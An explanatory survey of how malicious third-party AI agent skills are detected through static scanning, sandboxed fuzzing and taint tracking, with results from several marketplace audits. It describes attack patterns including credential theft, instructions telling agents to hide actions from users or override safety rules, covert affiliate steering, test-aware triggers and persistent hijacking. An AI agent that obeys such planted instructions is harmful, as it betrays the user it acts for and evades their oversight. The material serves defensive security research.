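# Automated fuzzing and sandboxed testing of third-party AI agent skills for predatory behaviour

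## Agent skills and the ways of checking them

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that gives an AI agent a new ability. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by itself, reading files, running commands and using online services on a user's behalf. With a skill for PDF forms, for example, the agent follows a procedure somebody else wrote instead of working one out. The AI company Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic made the format an open standard on 18 December 2025, according to a note later added to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). OpenAI's and Google's coding agents also support it.

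Many skills come from strangers, through public registries, or marketplaces, such as ClawHub and skills.sh. These registries list thousands of skills, and security researchers have already found hundreds of harmful ones. One way to check whether a skill is safe is to read its files. Another is to run it somewhere it can't do harm and watch what happens.

### What a skill contains and what it can reach

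The Agent Skills *Specification*, the text of the open standard, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a short block of metadata and continues as free-form instructions. The metadata must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters, covering what the skill does and when to use it. The skill's author may add folders for scripts, for reference documents, and for templates and data, as well as any other files. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) represents a skill as a triple, s = (M, C, I), made up of metadata, executable code and natural-language instructions. Harmful behaviour can be in the code, in the instructions, or split across both. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the split case, in which an instruction leads the agent to run a script that sends the data out.

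The host agent, which loads and follows the skill, reads this material in stages to save room in the model's context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's documentation page *Agent Skills* uses a PDF skill as an example. At startup the model receives only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. When a user asks for the text of a PDF, the request matches the description and the agent opens SKILL.md, whose body should stay under 5,000 tokens. The folder also holds a guide to filling in forms, which the agent does not open because this user has no form to fill in. Where the instructions mention a script, the agent runs it and the model receives only the output.

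Staged loading complicates testing. The model normally runs a skill's scripts without reading them, so an agent using a skill without complaint is no evidence that any person or model has looked at the code. A tester who asks only for text extraction may also never cause the agent to open the form-filling guide, whatever it contains. Test coverage, the share of a skill's possible behaviour that the tests exercise, therefore depends heavily on what the testers thought to ask for.

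A skill gets its access from the host agent, and the extent of that access varies by product. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, skills have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Skills that developers run through Anthropic's API run in a container with no network connection. For coding agents on a personal machine, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that installing a skill typically grants it the full privileges of the local user, with minimal scrutiny. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, adds that nothing separates the skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. An attacker whose malicious skill is installed can therefore steal from a machine without first having to break into it, as is usually necessary.

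*AgentTrap* (2026) places the trust boundary where outside content becomes working context for an agent with local capabilities. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends treating a skill as a software dependency. It singles out skills that fetch material from the web, because that material can change after the user has decided to trust the skill.

The format does little to limit any of this. An optional and still experimental field lists tools that are approved in advance, but it doesn't restrict the skill to those tools. Authors can use another optional field to say that the skill needs the internet. No field requires them to list the files that the skill will open or the addresses it will contact. A tester who wants a capability contract, a list of the resources and actions that the advertised task requires, generally has to work it out from the description.

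### When access becomes predatory

Suppose somebody publishes a skill that formats documents, and a user asks for a tidy version of a quarterly report. The skill's script opens the report, downloads a template and saves a good-looking result. Before downloading the template, the script also searches the home folder for files where programs store passwords, and it attaches what it finds to the download request.

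None of those operations is suspicious in itself, since most useful software opens files and sends web requests. A backup skill has to read the whole home folder and copy it to another computer. A skill that publishes websites reads a secret key from the machine's settings and sends it to the hosting company, which uses it to identify the customer. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that reading environment variables, the named settings where programs often keep such keys, can be ordinary configuration or covert theft. The formatter is malicious because its job did not require reading the passwords or sending them anywhere. The formatter is an invented example, but VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, describes a similar weather skill. It fetches the weather, but it also bundles the user's file of secret keys with the data and sends both to an outside address.

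The user's permission can matter as much as the skill's purpose. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of risky skills from real marketplaces, separates skills that an agent should always refuse from context-dependent ones. These can work safely when the user has explicitly authorised a limited action, but become dangerous when the user's intent is unclear or the agent oversteps it. For example, deleting old files is acceptable if the user asked for that, but not if the user only asked how much space they take up.

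A skill is predatory if it uses the access a user gave it to benefit someone else at the user's expense, beyond what the skill advertises. The term is not standard in research, where most studies use "malicious" but do not all mean the same thing by it. Liu, Chen and colleagues call a skill malicious if it shows at least one of six behaviours (stealing credentials, sending data out, running code from elsewhere, abusing privileges, manipulating the agent or hiding functions) and its implementation points to intentional abuse rather than an incidental bug. Ji and colleagues call a skill malware if its own contents, without a separately compromised system, cause an agent that faithfully follows it to produce effects the attacker intended. Neither definition depends on who benefits, so a skill written out of spite to wipe a disk is malicious under both, although "predatory" fits it poorly.

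At the other end of the range are skills that steal nothing. Unit 42 found a skill on ClawHub that posed as an adviser on overseas financial products. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a product list from an outside server before answering any question, and always to use the links on that list, which carried the publisher's affiliate tracking. The publisher could change the list at any time after installation. *A Finger on the Scale* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this sort of harm more generally as a violation of Skill Policy Integrity, which occurs when an undisclosed third-party objective systematically influences the agent's behaviour while the declared task, the available actions and the form of the output stay the same. Its example is a shopping skill whose plausible evaluation criteria happen to favour one brand, though the user still receives a valid recommendation.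 As with password theft, a stranger profits from something the user has delegated, but the traces are quite different, so a test built for one can easily miss the other.

Some skills are unsafe through negligence rather than malice. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, describe a smart-home skill whose instructions require the user's confirmation before unlocking any door. When the user asks the agent to unlock the front door, however, it opens without confirmation, because the confirmation step relies on keyboard input that fails silently when an agent runs the script. The skill also includes a general command path that bypasses the check. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security firm Snyk, likewise distinguish malicious skills from vulnerable ones. A VirusTotal post (2026)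 attributes many alarms to sloppy practice, such as excessive permissions or passwords left in the code.

A skill may do the same damage to the user whether its author is careless or a thief, but a careless author needs a bug report, while a thief needs a ban. It can be hard to tell which one wrote the skill from its files alone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that a key written into a skill may be a developer's mistake or the credential that lets stolen data into the attacker's server.

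### Rules, readers and sandboxes

Static scanning examines a skill's files without running it. The simplest kind applies fixed rules, and the scanners that Ji and colleagues surveyed use text patterns, malware signatures and analysis of the code's structure. A rule might flag any script that downloads a file and passes it straight to the command interpreter. Rules take little computing power and give repeatable results, but they catch only the problems their writers foresaw. They work poorly on prose, because an instruction to hide something from the user can be worded in many ways.

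A language model can read the skill's prose. The simplest scanner of this kind puts the skill's readable files into a prompt with a list of threats and asks for a verdict. The model can compare the description with the instructions and detect a mismatch, such as a formatter whose instructions involve passwords. But it has only the files it receives, and must infer what the code would do. Many scanners combine this method with pattern matching. Liu, Chen and colleagues, for example, matched patterns against scripts and also gave the instructions to a model.

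In dynamic testing, an agent runs a skill and the tester judges the skill by what happens. The tester needs a sandbox, an isolated and monitored environment from which the skill cannot reach real data or systems. Liu, Chen and colleagues used containers, which are sealed-off compartments within one computer, and recorded network traffic, file access and system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system). They also planted fake keys as decoys. Decoys make harmful behaviour much easier to identify, since a document formatter has no reason to send a login key anywhere. The sandbox in *OpenSkillRisk* replaces outside services with local stand-ins, which return fixed answers and log every call, so an agent can attempt a harmful action without harming anybody.

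Ji and colleagues argue for sandboxed testing because an attacker who disguises a file must still carry out the harmful act. To steal a password, for example, a skill must at some point read it and send it off. But a sandbox records only one run at a time, so if harmful behaviour starts only under a certain condition, its trigger, a run in which that condition never arises will not reveal it. A test-aware skill, for instance, starts its harmful behaviour only when it sees no sign of a test.

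Covert steering is hard to detect with any of the three methods. The files contain shopping advice, the network log contains nothing unusual, and each recommendation is defensible on its own because the harm comes from a tendency across many choices.

A language model can do three separate jobs in a dynamic audit, and a mistake in one looks nothing like a mistake in another:

- It can drive the skill, as the host agent. If this model declines or overlooks the harmful instruction, the harmful code never runs and the skill looks clean.
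- It can invent the test requests. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave a model each skill's name, description and declared entry points, and had it write three requests: a typical one, an unusual one and an adversarial one. Requests that miss the harmful part produce a clean record too.
- It can judge the record afterwards, as a model does in *OpenSkillRisk*. Here the evidence may be complete and the verdict still wrong.

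The judging can use fixed policies instead of a model. Ji and colleagues apply such policies, including one that forbids sending data from a sensitive file to an address outside an approved list.

### Fuzzing and the oracle problem

Fuzzing, a technique from ordinary software testing, automatically generates many varied inputs, guided by earlier results, to provoke a forbidden behaviour. To fuzz a program that displays images, a tester supplies a few valid image files. The fuzzer alters them at random and keeps the alterations that make the program run code it had not run before. After enough attempts, a malformed file may crash the program, and a crash is obvious without anyone having to study the results.

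A fuzzer can run a function that counts the days between two dates on a million pairs of dates without a single crash. Some of the results may still be wrong, and the tester can't tell which from the run alone. An oracle is the rule or model used to decide whether a run showed a violation, and the difficulty of finding a dependable one is called the oracle problem. Testers work around this problem by comparing results with those of a second program they trust, or by checking a property that must hold whatever the answer is. For example, swapping the two dates should change only the sign of the result.

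Skills are much closer to the date function than to the image viewer, because a skill that steals passwords while it formats a report appears to finish successfully. The inputs also differ in being plain-language requests, unlimited in number. Changing letters at random would mostly produce typos, so a model has to vary the meaning of the requests. The agent can also act differently on the same request, so Li, Wen and colleagues run each one several times.

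The oracle turns each safety rule that a skill declares into a forbidden path through the record of the run. For example, "Confirm before deleting" becomes a path from the user's request to a deletion with no confirmation. Checking for that path is mechanical, and the fuzzer uses runs that come close to it to choose the next request. This method works very well for detecting negligence. It is harder to apply to predatory behaviour because the rules come from the skill's own text, and someone who writes a skill to steal is unlikely to include a rule against stealing. An oracle for predatory skills has to take its forbidden paths from another source, such as planted decoys or a capability contract.

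### Recall, false positives and precision

Every one of these methods makes mistakes, and a single accuracy figure hides which kind. Suppose a marketplace holds 1,000 skills, 20 of them harmful, and a test gives these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful skills | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless skills | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful skills that the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are harmful, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three-quarters of the flagged skills are therefore harmless, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%.

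The low precision comes from the rarity of harmful skills. If the same test, with the same recall and false-positive rate, were run on 500 harmful and 500 harmless skills, it would flag 400 of the harmful ones and 25 of the harmless ones, and its precision would rise to 94%. Precision measured on a balanced collection is therefore a poor guide to precision in a marketplace where harmful skills are rare. Recall can't be calculated for a live marketplace because nobody has a complete list of its harmful skills, including the ones that every test missed.

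## What surveys of skill marketplaces have found

In early 2026 three teams tried to count the harmful skills on public marketplaces. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills (about 0.16%), the security firm Koi reported 341 among 2,857 (about 12%), and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk confirmed 76 among 3,984 (about 1.9%). The highest share is about 75 times the lowest. The marketplaces and standards of proof differ, but much of the gap comes from two mass-upload campaigns.

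### From 98,380 skills to 157

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues collected skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both sites crawl public GitHub repositories and list the skills they find without vetting them.

The team first searched every skill for 14 patterns drawn from known attacks and a pilot study of 200 skills. They checked the scripts with text-matching rules. One rule flags code that reads a setting with "key", "secret" or "token" in its name, and another flags requests that send data to an outside address. For the prose in SKILL.md, they also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether the text overrode the user's instructions, hid directives or pushed the agent towards unsafe actions. This left 4,287 candidates, 4.4% of the total.

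They then ran every candidate in their sandbox three to five times, with varying inputs and a time limit of 60 seconds. A skill went on to manual review if it did any of the following:

- sent a decoy key to an outside address
- contacted an address that its documentation didn't mention, or sent data unexpectedly
- unpacked disguised code that turned out to have a hidden function
- tried to gain administrator rights without an evident reason

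That happened with 762 skills, and two authors independently reviewed all of them. Each read the logs and the suspicious code, compared the skill's behaviour with its documentation, and gave a verdict with a confidence from 1 (uncertain) to 3 (definite). A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers called it malicious with a confidence of at least 2. They disagreed about nine skills and settled those using further evidence, such as captured network traffic. In total, they classified 157 skills as malicious.

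Most of the other 605 were harmless tools whose ordinary work looks like an attack, such as password managers and tools for authorised penetration testing. A smaller number contained dormant or unfinished code that did nothing harmful during the run. If the reviewers were right, the sandbox alarms alone had a precision of about 21%, even after the static filter had removed 96% of the collection.

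Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for their whole pipeline. They measured it on 300 skills, half drawn from the 157 that the pipeline had confirmed and half from skills that had matched no pattern. This sample mostly leaves out hard cases, like the password managers, so precision across a marketplace is probably lower.

### Why 157 is a floor

Skills that passed the static filter did not go into the sandbox, except for a check sample of 150. A skill that did harm in a way none of the 14 patterns described was counted among the 94,093 classed as likely benign. Two researchers read and ran the 150 sampled skills to build the harmless half of their test set, and replaced 12 others because they disagreed about them. Even a random sample of 150 with no harmful skills is compatible with a harmful share of up to about 2%, or nearly 1,900 skills.

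The status of the 4,130 candidates that matched a pattern but weren't among the 157 is also uncertain. When 413 of them were re-examined, 93.2% were judged to be dormant malware whose trigger had not arisen within 60 seconds, and 4.9% to be legitimate security tools. The other 1.9% were attacks that the sandbox had missed because they store something in one session and run it in a later one. If those shares held for all 4,130, they would add roughly 3,900 harmful skills and raise the prevalence from 0.16% to about 4%.

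That is hard to accept at face value. The 4,130 skills include the 605 rejected ones, most of which were benign according to the paper. That makes more than 300 harmless skills, but 4.9% of 4,130 is only about 200. The "dormant" verdict also relies on static analysis of code that did nothing when it ran, and according to the paper, such analysis can't reliably separate malice from ordinary function. The data seem compatible with anything from a sixth of one per cent to several per cent.

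### Two kinds of attacker and one busy publisher

Liu and colleagues divide most of the confirmed skills into two types. The 110 "Data Thieves" download and run outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, and they usually collect passwords or keys. The 16 "Agent Hijackers" override the agent's instructions but don't fetch outside code. One of these is an email skill that makes the agent add the attacker as a hidden recipient and tells it not to ask permission or mention this. Another, Slack Bridge, forbids the agent from using the tool it uses to ask the user questions. Eight other skills both fetch outside code and override instructions, and the remaining 23 do neither.

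One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Its skills impersonate 85 brands in 15 industries and all share the same 26 lines of text. In those lines, the publisher assures users that the skill never transmits their credentials, while the skill installs a script from the attacker's server.

This publisher also weakens the evidence that there are two types, because at least 83 of the 118 skills that run outside code came from that one template, and the statistical tests treat each copy as a separate observation. The distinction still matters for testing, because network monitoring can catch a suspicious download but won't flag an email skill for sending email. The paper recommends separate detection methods for the two types.

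The team reported all 157 skills to the registries. Maintainers had removed 147 by the time the team submitted the paper, and the latest version says all 157 have been removed or dropped from the index. The team treats this as independent confirmation of its verdicts, but it is fairly weak confirmation, since a maintainer who receives a documented malware report has little reason to keep the listing. Dropping a skill from an index also doesn't necessarily delete the GitHub repository behind it.

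### Why the audits of ClawHub found more

ClawHub is the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, audited it with the help of an OpenClaw agent. The audit covered all 2,857 skills then available, according to SC Media. Koi judged 341 of them malicious, and 335 of those seemed to belong to one campaign, which it called ClawHavoc.

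The instructions for a ClawHavoc skill present other software as a prerequisite. On Windows, they lead to a password-protected archive containing a keylogger, a program that records what the user types. On a Mac, they lead to a script that fetches further code, and The Hacker News (2026) identifies the eventual payload as Atomic Stealer, a data-stealing program. Koi's updated count on 16 February was 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

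Snyk's team scanned skills hosted on ClawHub up to 3 February, including some no longer available. They used fixed rules and language-model judges, then checked flagged skills by hand.

| Survey | Marketplace and date | Standard for counting a skill | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Suspicious behaviour in a sandbox, and two reviewers agree | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
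| Koi, first audit | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Auditors' verdict | 341 of 2,857 | 12% |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Auditors' verdict | 824 of over 10,700 | about 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, to 3 February 2026 | Scanner alarm, confirmed by hand | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, to 3 February 2026 | Critical scanner alarm only | 534 of 3,984 | 13.4% |

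Koi's figure of 12% and Snyk's of 1.9% come from much the same marketplace at about the same time, so the difference is probably due to their standards of proof. Snyk's team, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, did not have time to check every flagged skill, and they warn that the 76 they confirmed are not the total. In their scan, 13.4% of skills raised at least one critical alarm, which is close to Koi's figure, although the two teams may not have flagged the same skills. Unit 42 cites a higher estimate from the security firm Bitdefender, about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks.

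The surveys also used "malicious" in slightly different senses. The 76 skills Snyk counted as malicious include one that, by the team's own description, takes no malicious action as such. It inserts invisible characters into everything the agent writes and tries to persuade the agent to abandon its safety rules.

The comparison with Liu and colleagues also involves different marketplaces. An index of GitHub probably includes many skills that developers wrote for their own use, which add to the total without attracting attackers. People who upload to ClawHub, by contrast, want OpenClaw users to install their skills. The January snapshot also predates the first reports of coordinated campaigns against ClawHub. The sandbox ran Linux, so a skill with a Windows or macOS payload might not have done anything conclusively malicious there.

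Copies affect the counts more than any of these factors. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's count falls to 6 of 2,857, or 0.2%. Without the 85 brand impersonations, Liu and colleagues' count falls to 72 of 98,380, or 0.07%. Leaving out both groups shrinks the gap between the two rates from 75-fold to about threefold. Within Liu and colleagues' data, the malicious share is 0.19% on skillsmp.com and 0.08% on skills.rest, but the skillsmp.com share falls to 0.07% without the publisher of the brand impersonations.

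Copying remained common later in the year. The IT之家 news report *专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* describes TrojanPony, a campaign that the firm AIR Security traced back to July 2026. It had affected 487 code repositories by late November, 413 of them surviving copies of malicious skills.

A percentage of this kind therefore depends heavily on how many copies a few people uploaded. It is also a poor measure of a user's risk, because it counts a skill that nobody installed the same as a popular one. Weighting by download counts would help only a little, since attackers can inflate them, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out. The firms also have a commercial interest in the subject, because Koi, Snyk and Unit 42's parent company all offer tools against harmful skills.

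Later collections are larger but don't establish how common malicious skills are. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) covers 67,453 skill versions and examines where scanners disagree, but deliberately does not estimate prevalence. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports a count by the security firm Acronis but not the number of skills examined. In October 2026, VirusTotal published the third part of its series, which analyses 35,878 submitted skills, and a follow-up, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). Submissions are not a random sample of a marketplace, so the malicious share among them would not measure prevalence either.

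Any such count also goes out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues found 12.6 times as many skills when they repeated their collection later in 2026. An author can also add harmful code after a survey has passed a skill, as attackers did in a campaign on skills.sh covered in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

### Declared and actual behaviour

Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* surveyed 49,943 skills on OpenClaw's registry in early 2026. Using a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, it compared what each skill's metadata and description declared with what its code and instructions contained. Four out of five skills failed, meaning they could do something they hadn't declared or declared something they never used.

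Most of the mismatches appear to come from sloppy documentation. The team used rules and a language model to classify 163,754 of them by cause, and attributed 81.1% to developers' oversights and 18.9% to hostile intent. The share attributed to hostile intent was 96% for mismatches involving manipulation of the agent's instructions, 56% for those involving credentials, and 10% for those involving files.

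Unit 42 found that 2,490 skills (5.0%) contained a chain of steps that could amount to an attack, such as reading a secret and then transmitting it. It ran none of them and calls them candidates for review, so the 5.0% is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious. In the Liu study, whose static filter worked differently, reviewers confirmed only 3.7% of the candidates the filter flagged.

This is a problem for sandbox tests that take their capability contract from the skill's own description. An oracle that treated every undeclared action as a violation could flag a large part of the marketplace. If the classifier is accurate, the figures by capability suggest that undeclared file access should count for much less than an undeclared attempt to change the agent's instructions.

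### What the harmful skills do

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown. They labelled 632 separate problems in their 157 skills. A skill can appear in several rows of the table, and more than once in the same row.

| Behaviour | Instances |
|---|---|
| Downloading and running outside code | 159 |
| Steering the agent's decisions | 119 |
| Collecting keys and tokens from the machine's settings | 112 |
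| Sending data to an attacker's server | 86 |
| Overriding safety rules or earlier instructions | 39 |
| Leaking the agent's working context or other data | 35 |
| Opening files that hold passwords or keys | 17 |
| Hiding instructions in comments or invisible characters | 16 |
| Disguising code | 15 |
| Searching the disk for keys and settings | 13 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 12 |
| Running arbitrary system commands | 5 |
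| Asking for excessive permissions | 4 |

In the survey, SKILL.md files contained 84.2% of these problems and scripts contained only 8.5%, so a scanner that checks only code would miss most of them.

Credential theft is the most common aim, and 107 of the 157 skills collect credentials. One workflow skill searches the folders where programs keep login keys, gathers other secrets from the machine's settings and sends everything to an address presented as an analytics service. Another copies a legitimate 484-line presentation skill and adds three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploads the user's files to an outside server.

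Many skills that install malware contain none themselves. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, the skills that VirusTotal found often looked clean and told the agent to fetch the harmful program from elsewhere. The security firm ESET describes a group of "debugging helper" skills that tried to open remote-control connections inside the local network, which resembled a laboratory exercise, but also downloaded scripts that installed a cryptocurrency miner and stole login keys. ESET notes that the malicious purpose may appear only two or more stages after the skill itself. For safety, Liu and colleagues monitored outgoing traffic without forwarding it, so their sandbox could record the first request but not what a downloaded program would have done next.

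Hijacking can continue after the task ends. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that change how an agent will behave the next time it starts. Unit 42 found early ClawHub skills that scheduled recurring jobs on the user's computer, which kept the attacker connected even after the user removed the skill. Plan Refine, a skill in the Liu dataset, redirects all requests meant for Anthropic's Claude models to the attacker's server and substitutes another model. The attacker then receives every prompt and document, while the user may notice only that the answers have changed.

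The surveys appear to differ on how often attackers combine manipulation with code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious code in all their confirmed malicious skills and prompt injection, meaning hidden or deceptive instructions to the model, in 91%. In the Liu dataset, only eight skills both override instructions and run outside code. Most of this difference is probably due to how the surveys label instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count any deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, whereas Liu and colleagues classify many such instructions as steering the agent's decisions, a category that often occurs together with outside code.

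### Promotion, enrolment and token draining

There is much less evidence about skills that profit from a user without stealing data or installing malware. Neither the 14 patterns that Liu and colleagues searched for nor Snyk's scanning policies describe paid recommendations or inflated bills. In Unit 42's comparison of declared and actual behaviour, financial, destructive and social-engineering motives together accounted for under 1% of hostile mismatches. Covert promotion could still be common, because a skill can favour its sponsor without using any undeclared capability.

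The clearest cases come from Unit 42's investigation of ClawHub between February and May 2026, which describes five harmful skills that the marketplace had not blocked. One is money-radar, the financial adviser with hidden affiliate links. It targeted users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and its list held about 60 products in eight categories. Ordinary affiliate fraud replaces a link that somebody was about to click, but money-radar also produced the advice that led to the click.

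Another of the five, letssendit, enrolled agents in a cryptocurrency scheme:

1. Agents that had installed the skill paid cryptocurrency into a wallet controlled by the operator, acting on the skill's instructions.
2. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new token at its lowest price, before distributing any to them.
3. The token then went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' activity for real demand.
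4. The operator could sell at the higher price, at the later buyers' expense.

Unit 42 does not say how many agents were involved or how much money was lost. *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) reports a related recruitment method in which fake AI personas spread malicious ClawHub skills that led to cryptocurrency scams and the theft of private keys.

An agent can be enrolled through a skill that is harmless at first. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, supplies a skill that runs every few hours without supervision and downloads its instructions again whenever a new version appears. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that Moltbook's operator could use this mechanism to take control of agents belonging to 1.5 million users, though they do not accuse it of doing so. Testing the skill's current version could not rule out such a takeover, because the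 instructions can change later.

These surveys give no confirmed case or count of token draining, in which a skill makes the agent consume far more paid model usage than the task needs. The closest behaviour they report is cryptocurrency mining, which uses the user's computing power and electricity. Token draining would be harder to detect than mining, which requires a recognisable program. If a skill made an agent reread the same long document ten times, the only sign would be a larger bill, and a tester would need to know the task's normal cost to notice it.

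## Experiments that run a skill in a monitored sandbox

In the survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues, most sandbox alarms were false, and people had to review every one. In July 2026, Ji and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published SkillDetonate, a tool that tries to automate that review. It runs a skill in a sandbox and tracks any sensitive data the skill picks up. It raises an alarm only when that data is on its way to an unapproved address, or when the skill changes or installs something outside its permitted area, so merely opening a password file doesn't trigger one.

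### How SkillDetonate follows a secret

An agent's log of its own actions leaves out much of what happens. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a helper script that reads a user's login keys and uploads them. The agent's log records only the command that started the script and omits the keys and the upload address.

SkillDetonate therefore monitors system calls, including those of helper scripts. It records them with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. The agent needs no changes. Ji and colleagues used a coding agent called opencode with a DeepSeek model, and testers can substitute another.

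A separate layer handles every attempt to open a file:

- If the file belongs to the skill, it opens normally.
- If the file is on a list of sensitive files, such as login keys, the program receives a marker like #data7 instead of the contents.
- Any other file appears not to exist.

SkillDetonate's layer never reads the real secrets, so a skill that tries to steal one gets only a marker. Unlike the sandbox in the Liu survey, SkillDetonate also lets the skill connect to the internet.

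The marker also labels the data, and SkillDetonate follows that label in three places, a technique called taint tracking. Between programs, it labels everything that a program writes after reading a labelled file, and then any program that reads the result. Within a program, it labels values computed from the marker, which covers a script that encodes a secret and sends it without saving it first. The third place is the model's context, which a system-call monitor can't inspect. The agent has seen only the marker, so if #data7 appears in a later command, the data must have come from the sensitive file.

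The invented report formatter from earlier can show how this works with one fake login key:

1. The formatter's script opens the key file. It receives #data7, and SkillDetonate labels the script's process.
2. The script writes what it received to a temporary file, which takes on the label.
3. A compression program reads the temporary file and produces an archive. The text "#data7" may no longer be visible in the archive, but the archive is labelled because the program that wrote it had read a labelled file.
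4. An upload program reads the archive and takes on the label too.
5. The upload program connects to a server that is not on the list of approved addresses, and SkillDetonate reports a leak.

Searching the outgoing traffic for the fake key would have failed at step 3. Tracking reads and writes also works on encrypted data, because it doesn't depend on the content of the bytes. But it is imprecise, because if a program reads a key for a good reason and then writes an unrelated file, that file is labelled too.

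The leak in step 5 breaks the confidentiality rule, under which data from sensitive files must not reach an outside address unless the tester has approved it. Under a second rule, for integrity, once the agent has read the skill, it may write only to permitted folders, such as the skill's own, and the skill may not install, download or run a program from an untrusted source.

Both rules work without a model's judgment, but someone has to write the lists they depend on. A backup skill that copies login keys to the user's own server would break the confidentiality rule until the tester approved that server. The email skill that adds the attacker as a hidden recipient might break neither rule, because the message leaves through the user's normal mail provider.

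Some skills write new instructions while they run. When a skill creates a text file of instructions in its own folder, SkillDetonate gives it to the agent in the same session, as if the file had been there from the start. Without this step, the agent might stop before reaching the harmful part.

### Results on planted and real attacks

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on attacks from *SkillJect* (2026), which hid harmful scripts in ordinary skills from ClawHub. Those scripts leak information, gain higher privileges, write to files outside the agent's workspace or open a backdoor. Ji and colleagues left out social-engineering attacks and tested the remaining skills in their original form and two disguised forms, which made 450 malicious test cases and 150 harmless ones.

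SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the malicious cases across the first three forms of the attacks. It caught 89.3% on a fourth form, which used another research team's disguise, and averaged 94.8% over all four. The 89.3% is probably the fairer figure, because Ji and colleagues designed the other two disguises themselves.

The false-positive rate was 2%, or three false alarms in 150 cases. Those cases are three versions each of 50 harmless skills, so they are weaker evidence than 150 separate skills would be. Even with 150 separate skills, three false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

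The team then removed one component at a time:

| Version of SkillDetonate | Recall, all three forms | Recall on skills that write their instructions at run time | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.7% | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| Without taint tracking | 95.8% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| Without feeding new instructions to the agent | 74.7% | 30.0% | 0.7% |

Taint tracking mainly reduces SkillDetonate's false alarms and hardly affects how many attacks it catches. Without it, any harmless skill that opens a sensitive file or uses the network looks much like one that steals data. Feeding instructions back matters only for skills that write instructions as they run, but it lets SkillDetonate catch nearly all the attacks from those skills instead of missing most of them.

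Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful skills. Of the 703 available, they ran only the 622 whose harm they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox and observe in system calls. SkillDetonate caught 87.3% of these, averaged over the originals and two disguised forms. If the other 81 skills count as misses, recall falls to about 77% (calculated here, not reported in the study). Ji and colleagues attribute the exclusions to engineering limits. Excluding those skills is reasonable for judging the method, but a marketplace would still need to decide whether each one is malicious.

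A leading static scanner caught 98.6% of the same real skills in their original form but only about 10% of the disguised copies. SkillDetonate's recall stayed between 83.8% and 90.5%.

On the undisguised skills, however, SkillDetonate caught 87.6%, fewer than the static scanner and only slightly more than the 84.1% that the same DeepSeek agent caught by reading the files. Running the skill helped much more on the SkillJect attacks, where the agent caught 55.3% of the originals by reading and SkillDetonate caught 98.0%. Running skills is therefore useful mainly against attackers who try to hide. Tests on today's marketplace malware may understate the benefit, since attackers have had little reason to disguise skills that nobody was checking.

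Ji and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate for harmless skills taken at random from a marketplace. In the Liu survey, password managers and similar tools were the main source of false alarms. If the 50 harmless skills include few such tools, the 2% false-positive rate is too optimistic.

Each test took 153 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the static scanner, and used about 14,100 model tokens. At that rate, a single sandbox would need about 177 days to test 100,000 skills, although many sandboxes can run in parallel. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, the delay is acceptable for a check that runs once, at installation.

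### When the agent doesn't follow the harmful instruction

Most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed contained a harmful instruction that the agent read but did not carry out. The agent might have judged an optional download unnecessary, or refused it. Other skills needed something the sandbox lacked, such as a working account or an attacker's server that was still online. A few ran past the 900-second time limit.

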